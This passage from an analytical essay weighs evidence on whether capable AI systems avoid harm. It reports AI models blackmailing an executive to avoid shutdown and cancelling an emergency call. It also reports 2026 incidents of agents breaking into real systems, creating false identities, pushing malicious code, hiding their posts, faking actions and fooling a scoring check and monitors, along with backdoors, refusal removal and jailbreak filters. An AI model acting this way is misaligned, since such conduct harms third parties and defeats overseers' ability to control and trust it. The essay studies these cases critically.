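Developers use that control in harmlessness training. In one common method, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This requires many human judgements, and the people making them have to read a lot of disturbing text.

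In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced most of the human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. Their method works like this:

1. The model answers a harmful request, for example for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers give it one of the principles and have it criticise its answer, then write a better one.
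3. They train the model on the improved answers.
4. The model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and an AI judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better.
5. A scoring model learns from these judgements, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well.

Constitutions have since become much longer. The one Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has more than 20,000 words and mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will cope better with cases nobody foresaw. Claude helps write training examples based on the document. A few rules are absolute, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. In all other cases, Claude is meant to weigh benefits against harms, much as the planner does with w. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Deliberative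 Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI teaches models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about the relevant passages before answering.

In some ways this method is better than any available for people. Developers can choose every example a model learns from, test it on thousands of temptations before releasing it, and go back to an earlier version if it turns out badly. But for several reasons, the resulting disposition doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid harming people.

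The training rewards answers that a judge rates as harmless. A model could get high ratings by caring about people or by learning what judges look for. The two produce the same answers wherever the judge is reliable, but different ones when the judge can't tell that an answer is harmful.

A model will also meet situations unlike any in its training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a fairly hopeful view of this. It argues that strange, inhuman motives would make a model's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, but that present models' good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is somewhat reassuring even if their motives are strange. This is reasonable when a situation differs modestly from what a model has seen. It is less reassuring when the model has far more power than before, because nobody can safely test a model in such situations beforehand.

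Other people can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with almost any request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 openly available models depended on a single direction in their internal activity. When the researchers erased that direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but lost very little of their ability. This is direct evidence that skill and restraint are separable in a model, and it is much clearer than the evidence from patients with brain injuries.

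Partly for this reason, companies don't rely on a model's disposition alone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. In a test with 10,000 attempts to trick the model, these filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The filters don't depend on the model's motives, just as a locked medicine cabinet doesn't depend on a nurse's.

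Finally, harmlessness training covers only what developers class as harmful. An army that buys an AI to select targets will want it to help kill some people. Anthropic is also not certain that its training works. In its constitution, it tells Claude to put supporting human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and could have left Claude with bad values that it hasn't detected.

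### Having something to lose

People with bad dispositions often behave well anyway because misconduct is expensive. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, the threat of punishment deters an agent that cares only about its own payoff when

g < p × L

where g is what it would gain from the offence, p is the chance that someone detects and punishes it, and L is what the punishment would cost it. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, p has to be more than 10%. If the authorities also take back the gain, the offender keeps it only when it escapes. The condition then becomes (1 − p) × g < p × L, and a little over 9% is enough. If punishment costs the agent nothing, L is 0, and no rate of detection will deter it.

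A fine can't hurt a machine that owns nothing, and neither can prison if the machine doesn't mind waiting. Switching a machine off hurts it only by putting its goal at risk, and only if nobody else is pursuing that goal. Suppose that several copies of a machine contribute equally to one goal. The authorities would switch off only the copy they catch, so the loss would be a fraction of the loss from switching them all off.

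| Copies | Loss from one shutdown | Detection needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | More than 10% |
| 2 | 50 | More than 20% |
| 5 | 20 | More than 50% |
| 10 or more | 10 or less | No rate is enough |

The authorities could restore the original loss by switching off every copy whenever they caught one. A company can do this to a model that runs only on its own servers, though it might hesitate if hospitals and banks depended on the model. Nobody can switch off every copy once the model's files are on thousands of private computers.

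Harmful behavior could be easier to detect in an AI than in a person. A developer can record everything a model writes and rerun the same situation thousands of times to see what it does, which an employer can't do with an accountant. Even if a machine can't lose money, the company behind it usually can, so liability can give the company a reason to build a safer machine. This works less well when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets.

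### Hanson's case for law-abiding machines

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about whether machines share their values and more about whether machines obey a law that both sides accept. He compares machines to immigrants. If you had to move to another country, you would look for one where people wanted your skills, sold things you liked cheaply and didn't rob you. You probably wouldn't consult a survey of their values. He thinks that, for the same reason, we should welcome capable, law-abiding machines that get what they want through trade, whatever that is.

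Hanson extends this to a time when machines are far more capable than people. He compares choosing their values to choosing a country to retire to. People would have few skills to sell, but they could live comfortably on their property as long as the machines respected it. He hopes the machines would respect it because they would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he adds that if robots gain power gradually and obey the law at every step, they will have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate retirees.

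Yampolskiy and Fox agree that law, trade and other familiar restraints may be enough while AIs have near-human intelligence, and perhaps humanlike motives. They reject extending this to machines far more intelligent than us, at least if those machines don't have humanlike minds, because fear and hope of gain would no longer restrain them, as Fox and Shulman had argued. Yampolskiy and Fox also expect a roughly human-level machine to become superhuman soon, which would make the safe period short.

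Yampolskiy and Fox consider whether machines could prove their good character while they are still weak enough to punish. Unlike a person, an AI can show its source code, and early AIs might have good reason to adopt dispositions that others could verify. If people kept checking, those dispositions might last until the AI was too powerful to punish. But an AI that could fake a good disposition would do even better. Yampolskiy and Fox warn that apparent kindness will do more harm than good if machines get better at faking it faster than people get better at checking.

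*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a rough condition for when a powerful AI would rob people. At first sight, it pays to take someone's property when

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the person would produce with it

Suppose the property is worth 100, taking it costs 30, and its owner would produce 50 with it. Robbery gains the AI 70, which is more than 50, so the AI robs the owner. Now suppose other AIs trade less with one that breaks the law, which costs the robber another 40. Robbery then gains only 30, and the AI leaves the owner alone. Hanson's hope depends on that extra cost. It would be large if the other AIs feared for their own property, but they might see robbing humans as a separate matter. European states kept agreements with one another for long periods while taking land from people outside those agreements. The comparison with retirees is also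 too optimistic, because most workers love someone who is retired and expect to retire themselves, while no AI expects to become human.

Byrnes has a more basic objection, which applies near human level too. He thinks law works because about 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who break them. Most judges and police officers are therefore honest, and they can deal with the few who aren't. If none of the machines cared about norms for their own sake, every inspector could be corrupt, and so could those who inspect them. His 99% is a guess, and he is probably too pessimistic about checks and balances, since companies already get a lot of useful work from employees they don't fully trust. But Hanson assumes the machines are "law-abiding", and deterrence alone makes machines obey only when they expect to get caught.

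### Building in obedience, or offering rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose making obedience to the law part of the machine's disposition. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are completely loyal to their users and would commit crimes for them. Some of the soldiers and clerks a dictator needs may refuse an illegal order, but obedient machines would carry it out. The researchers therefore want developers to design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse to break a wide range of laws even when the user insists. The law could place duties on such agents without giving them any rights.

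A law is more precise than an instruction to be good, and people who disagree about ethics can often accept the same law. But the law permits a great deal of harm, such as ruining a competitor or persuading a lonely man to spend his savings on a game. Some laws require harm. Seyss-Inquart's deportation orders had the force of law in the occupied Netherlands, and a machine that followed them would have sent people to their deaths. A commenter on Hanson's post also objected that if engineers know how to make a machine value obedience to the law, they can presumably make it value other things, such as not hurting people. Law-following AI is therefore a proposal about what to train for, and it faces the same problems as other harmlessness training.

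Salib and Goldstein (2024) would instead give AIs something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people and human-level AIs with different goals could each have reason to attack before the other does. For example, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

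Suppose next that AIs can own property and make enforceable contracts, and that years of trade are worth an extra 4 to each side. Peace is now worth 7 to each, more than the 5 from a surprise attack, so neither side has a reason to attack if it expects the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think these economic rights matter more for safety than a right to decent treatment would, because a trader who attacks gives up the gains from future trade.

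The example also shows that the proposal would fail if trade with people were worth less than 2 to the AI, because a surprise attack would again be the AI's better option. Property could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it hire people and buy computers. Rights are no use to a machine whose goal doesn't depend on owning anything. Some US states have moved away from granting AI rights, with Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passing laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

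### Speed, copies and scale

"Human-level" describes what one system can do, but people would probably soon copy a successful system. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A machine that worked all of them and thought ten times as fast would do as much as 42 people, and ten thousand copies would do the work of 420,000. A medical chatbot with Shipman's motives could advise millions of people, whereas he could treat only one patient at a time.

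Copying also removes the variety that protects people from one another. If 1% of people would abuse a certain position, about 10 of every 1,000 people who hold it will be dangerous, and the other 990 can try to stop them. Now suppose an employer fills all 1,000 positions with copies of one machine that has a 1% chance of being dangerous. The average number of dangerous workers is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that there are none and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are dangerous, with no honest colleagues to report them.

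Human conspirators have to trust each other, share the proceeds and worry about informers. Copies of an AI that all want the same outcome, rather than each wanting to benefit itself, would have much less to quarrel about. Large crimes also need many people to go along with them. In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants were much less likely to keep giving shocks once two other teachers had refused. If those teachers had been copies of the participant, they would probably have refused only when the participant was about to refuse too.

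Copies of a language model are less uniform than this suggests. They behave differently when given different instructions or documents, and the same copy can answer one question in several ways. An employer can also use models from several companies and have them check each other. One commenter on Hanson's post argued that law could restrain machines only if many of them competed, so that none could seize control. Models trained on much the same text needn't share goals, though they may share more weaknesses than their makers expect.

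Uniformity can also work in people's favour. A developer who finds that a model has been misjudging a dose can correct every copy on its own servers in a day, whereas if one doctor discovers that she has been making this mistake, others may go on making it for years. If a model reliably cared about patients, none of its million copies would murder them as Harold Shipman did, and no medical school could guarantee that of its graduates.

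## What capable AI systems have done in tests and in the world

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly put models in situations where hurting someone would help the models finish a task, because asking a model whether it cares about people proves little. In 2026, some models also attacked real people and companies during tests that went wrong.

These models may or may not be human-level. If a model is below human level, the harm it does can't by itself refute the necessity claim, as the harm done by a competent human poisoner can. But the models in the 2026 incidents worked for many hours, recovered from setbacks and invented false identities. Their conduct is the best evidence so far on whether machines stop causing harm as their planning skill approaches ours.

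### Blackmail at an invented company

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had 16 models from several companies handle email at an invented firm. In the best-known version, the researchers instructed the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody mentioned blackmail, but the researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down.

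Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then threatened him anyway. When the firm had no plan to replace the model and no new strategy that conflicted with the model's instructions, the models did not blackmail him. In this they resembled the coffee robot that resists being switched off more than an agent that enjoys hurting people.

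In a harsher version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. Most of the models were willing to cancel it.

The researchers also instructed the models not to put human safety at risk or use people's private affairs as leverage. Blackmail became much less common, falling in one comparison from 96% to 37%, but it didn't stop. The models were given these instructions at the start of every run, so those that still resorted to blackmail had been told not to.

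Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has completed this test without blackmailing anyone. Anthropic attributes the improvement to changes in training, and found that examples explaining why an act is wrong worked better than examples that only showed a model declining to do it. The improvement is therefore evidence about harmlessness training, not intelligence. It is also little evidence of how models behave in other situations, since Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than Haiku 4.5, attacked a real company during a different test in 2026.

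### How far bad training spreads

After Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to eight unrelated questions. The researchers had chosen those questions to bring out the effect, and the rate was about 6% on a larger set they had fixed in advance. According to a later study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models, and it didn't appear when the training code was secure.

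Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. This model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present but almost never without it, although its intelligence was the same in both cases. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have judged the model safe.

### Whether safety scores rise with ability

If more intelligent models are less harmful, safety scores should rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by combining each model's results on general benchmarks into a single capabilities score, then checking how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. About half followed it closely.

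| Relation to general ability | What the benchmarks measured |
|---|---|
| Safety scores rose strongly | Alignment, truthfulness, overseeing other AIs, resistance to a fixed set of attacks |
| Little relation | Bias, calibration, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model |
| Safety scores fell | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), knowledge useful for weapons |

This is weaker support for the tendency claim than it looks. Many of these benchmarks ask which answer is true or which reply is better, and more capable models will naturally know this. Such knowledge is moral competence in Myers and Everett's sense, but it doesn't show whether a model is motivated to avoid harm. More capable models have also usually had more safety training, so a correlation across models can't separate the effects of training and intelligence. The paper's point was that companies could present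 ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

Those models date from 2024 and mostly answered questions. More recently, researchers have studied how models behave during long tasks, where the most capable model doesn't always behave best. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported on Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies only to selected organisations. Mythos 5 used slanted reasoning to justify continuing a task more often than Anthropic's less capable models did, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

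### The break-in at Hugging Face

AISI had reason to look closely at Mythos 5 because several models, including this one, had gone after real targets that summer. The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI started a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task unaided. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The agents were meant to work separately, and faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible.

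OpenAI later let in three outside researchers, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days on the premises:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages through a shared system for installing software.
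2. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how an agent had got its flag, so they set out to fool it.
4. They went looking for information about the scoring program at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent found working credentials, others found security flaws, and about 700 joined the attack.

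Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program, not steal answers. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get around. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first evening. They carried out the attack skillfully, but they were acting on a false belief, as people do in many crimes.

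The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. At least one called the attack malicious and stayed out. In Milgram's experiments, seeing someone refuse made people much more likely to stop, but here the agents that arrived later found hundreds of others already taking part.

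Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. Criminals who each want a share of the money rarely do that. But the agents' cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

According to OpenAI's own report, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and exposed some private data and credentials. OpenAI says customers' data and services were unaffected. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to a lawsuit California has since brought.

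Some of this account may need correcting. The researchers had to rely on often unreliable AI models for much of the reading, and they couldn't run the main model involved, an internal prototype. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say they disclosed any important removals. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained actions that the agents had faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small trials, but a more thorough one would have been harder to spot.

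### The software maintainer

AISI's own test went wrong in the same month. It had asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs for Mythos 5.

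| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into free software that the public uses. It researched the software's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. As part of the same effort, the model also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts, so the nine runs aren't independent.

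AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but the instructions didn't forbid it either, because AISI had assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need to be told. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible, but in others the model went outside the task even though it had everything it needed to solve it properly.

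### Anthropic's four cases

Two days after AISI found the problem, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. It found a fourth in August. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake by the people running the test had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed the cases in September:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
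- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic changed its view of these cases. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. By September it thought the models had leaned towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It faulted the models for biased reasoning and for recklessness, by which it meant a readiness to continue with a task even when this could lead to harm.

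Researchers tested the first fault by going back to a point in the record of Mythos 5's run, changing the evidence, and letting the model continue. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but about as likely to attack. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt that the systems were real. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to call them signs of a real system than the model that was working on the task.

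Anthropic also reran the internal research model from points before it decided to stop. The model kept attacking in most of the reruns, which makes its original decision look less reassuring.

### Autumn disclosures

More cases came out in the autumn. Early in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). OpenAI then began to publish incidents regularly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch. Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the new incidents critical but had taken months to find them.

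On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company admitted internally to at least 80 cases in which agents exceeded their limits, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint names Wikimedia and Australian government sites among the targets and alleges that some intrusions reached employees' personal data. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. No court has ruled on the claims.

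Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions but isn't sure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

In another October case, a company called Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, for administrators' credentials. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says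 the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

Some people have suspected rogue AI of causing ordinary computer failures. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority all had computer failures in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

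### Grading the cases

None of these reports describes a bodily injury. The victims lost data, time and privacy, or somebody tried to trick them. The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide allege deaths, but they concern conversations rather than attacks by agents, and Waymo's cars injure people only by accident. So the 2026 incidents are evidence about intrusion and deception, but they don't show that a model would physically hurt a real person to finish a task.

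Criminal law's grades of blame fit some of the cases better than others.

| Case | What happened to real people or companies | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in, some data exposed, two weeks of work | Purpose for the break-in; knowledge or recklessness for the cost |
| Software maintainer | Attempted deception | Purpose if the model took the maintainer for a real person; otherwise recklessness |
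| Mythos 5's package | Fifteen systems infected, a database opened | Recklessness, perhaps knowledge |
| Opus 4.7 | Data copied and deleted | Purpose for the attack; negligence about permission |
| Internal research model | Accounts broken into | Negligence until it stopped |
| Email scripts | Nothing | No harm to grade |

The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of deliberate harm. The agents probably wouldn't have broken in if they had already known how the scoring program worked, so by the test that Ward and colleagues propose, the break-in was a means to that knowledge. The two weeks of work at Hugging Face served no purpose for the agents, but they accepted it, as Bob accepted the loss of Alice's car.

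Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic calls the model's behaviour reckless, but recklessness in criminal law requires awareness of the risk, which Opus 4.7 seems hardly to have considered.

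Mythos 5 is harder to place, because everything depends on whether it took its victims to be real.

### Did the models think it was a game?

An obvious weakness of the blackmail experiment is that the scenario looks contrived, with an email about an affair in the same inbox as a plan to shut the model down. The model may have been continuing a story like the many it was trained on. To check this, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 first label the situation as a test or real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs it labeled real and under 7% of those it labeled a test.

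A model may behave better when it suspects a test, which would make good scores weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, which privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts. However, a model doesn't always act on what it says about its situation, so the comparison between Claude Opus 4's two kinds of run is only suggestive.

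In the summer's incidents, the suspicion had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 wrote that its victims were simulated, then attacked them. If it believed this, it resembles an actor who fires a gun after the props department has told him it isn't loaded. We would blame the props department. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions did say that there was no internet access.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this excuse. They rebuilt the situation in a simulation and gave the model a summary of what it had done so far. In some versions they let it continue, and in others they asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

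The edits didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. The Indian Express reports that the model's bad arguments about who was real always favoured the conclusion that the targets were simulated. An honest but careless reasoner would sometimes mistake a simulated target for a real one.

This resembles an embezzler persuading himself that he is only borrowing the money. Under the Model Penal Code, such a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it's true, unless he actually believes it's false. Nobody can settle whether Mythos 5 actually believed its own account. Anthropic found weak signs in the model's internal activity that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. In its September review, Anthropic also found that the model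 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

The targets in AISI's experiment really were simulated, so a model that said so was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that this complicates the analysis, but recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. That seems right to me here, since the same model had already done the same thing to a real maintainer.

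### Missing safeguards and careless companies

The testers had switched off filters that the public versions of these models have, and had asked the models to hack something. Anthropic therefore thinks that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also checked the three incidents that it studied in depth and found that the filters on Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked them.

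This is a strong objection to anyone who uses the incidents to estimate the danger from the chatbot on their phone. But it doesn't support the claim that intelligence necessarily makes a model harmless, because if that were true, the model would have been harmless with the filters off. Testing without filters also shows the model's motives more clearly.

Filters and monitors can also fail. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

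Others blame the organizations that ran the tests. California accuses OpenAI of running dangerous tests without adequate isolation, and AISI admits that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes what happened to both a security failure and faults in the model. That is the most sensible reading. Poor security is negligent, but a well-behaved model wouldn't exploit it. Being assigned to hack explains less of the agents' behavior in the Trajectory Labs case, where their task was to obtain some answers. The order never to give up probably explains a lot, and employers often give people orders like that.

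The more alarming readings of the incident go beyond the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. That forecast depends on abilities that the July agents didn't have. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. He is describing something that happened, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate that part of the incident.

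### Signs of better behaviour

Models released after Mythos 5 have behaved better in reconstructions of the incidents. In one, Anthropic gave models a faulty task that they could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. For its October review, Anthropic restarted models from a point in the record of AISI's worst run. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of these restarts, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

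Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning on questions held back for testing. But in its September reconstruction, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows what they would do if they were sure that the victims were real, and no responsible tester can create that situation.

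If training explains why the newer models behave better, they support the view that developers can make AI much less harmful, but not the view that intelligence itself makes AI less harmful. Mythos 5 was more capable than earlier Claude models and behaved worse, while its successors behaved better without being less intelligent.

Developers have also rated their own models as low risk. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour in Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found its behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. These ratings cover much more than hacking exercises and may be right about most of what a model does. But Anthropic concedes that its checks before release did not reveal any sign of misconduct this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution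 and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The best evidence that such acts are rare comes from Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic looked more closely at the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. The rate was much higher in AISI's test, where Mythos 5 showed the same kind of behaviour in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%.

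Both figures can be right because the situations differed. Anthropic's transcripts came from tests and training, and in most of them Claude had neither an open connection nor an impossible task. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 always had an open connection and sometimes had an impossible task. How often an AI does harm depends heavily on the situation, as obedience did in Milgram's experiments, so a single rate for either would be uninformative.

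Neither figure measures ordinary use. AISI says that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Because people use these models on an enormous scale, this is some evidence that such activity is rare, but the evidence would be stronger if victims reliably noticed it. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and it says that neither had detected anything.
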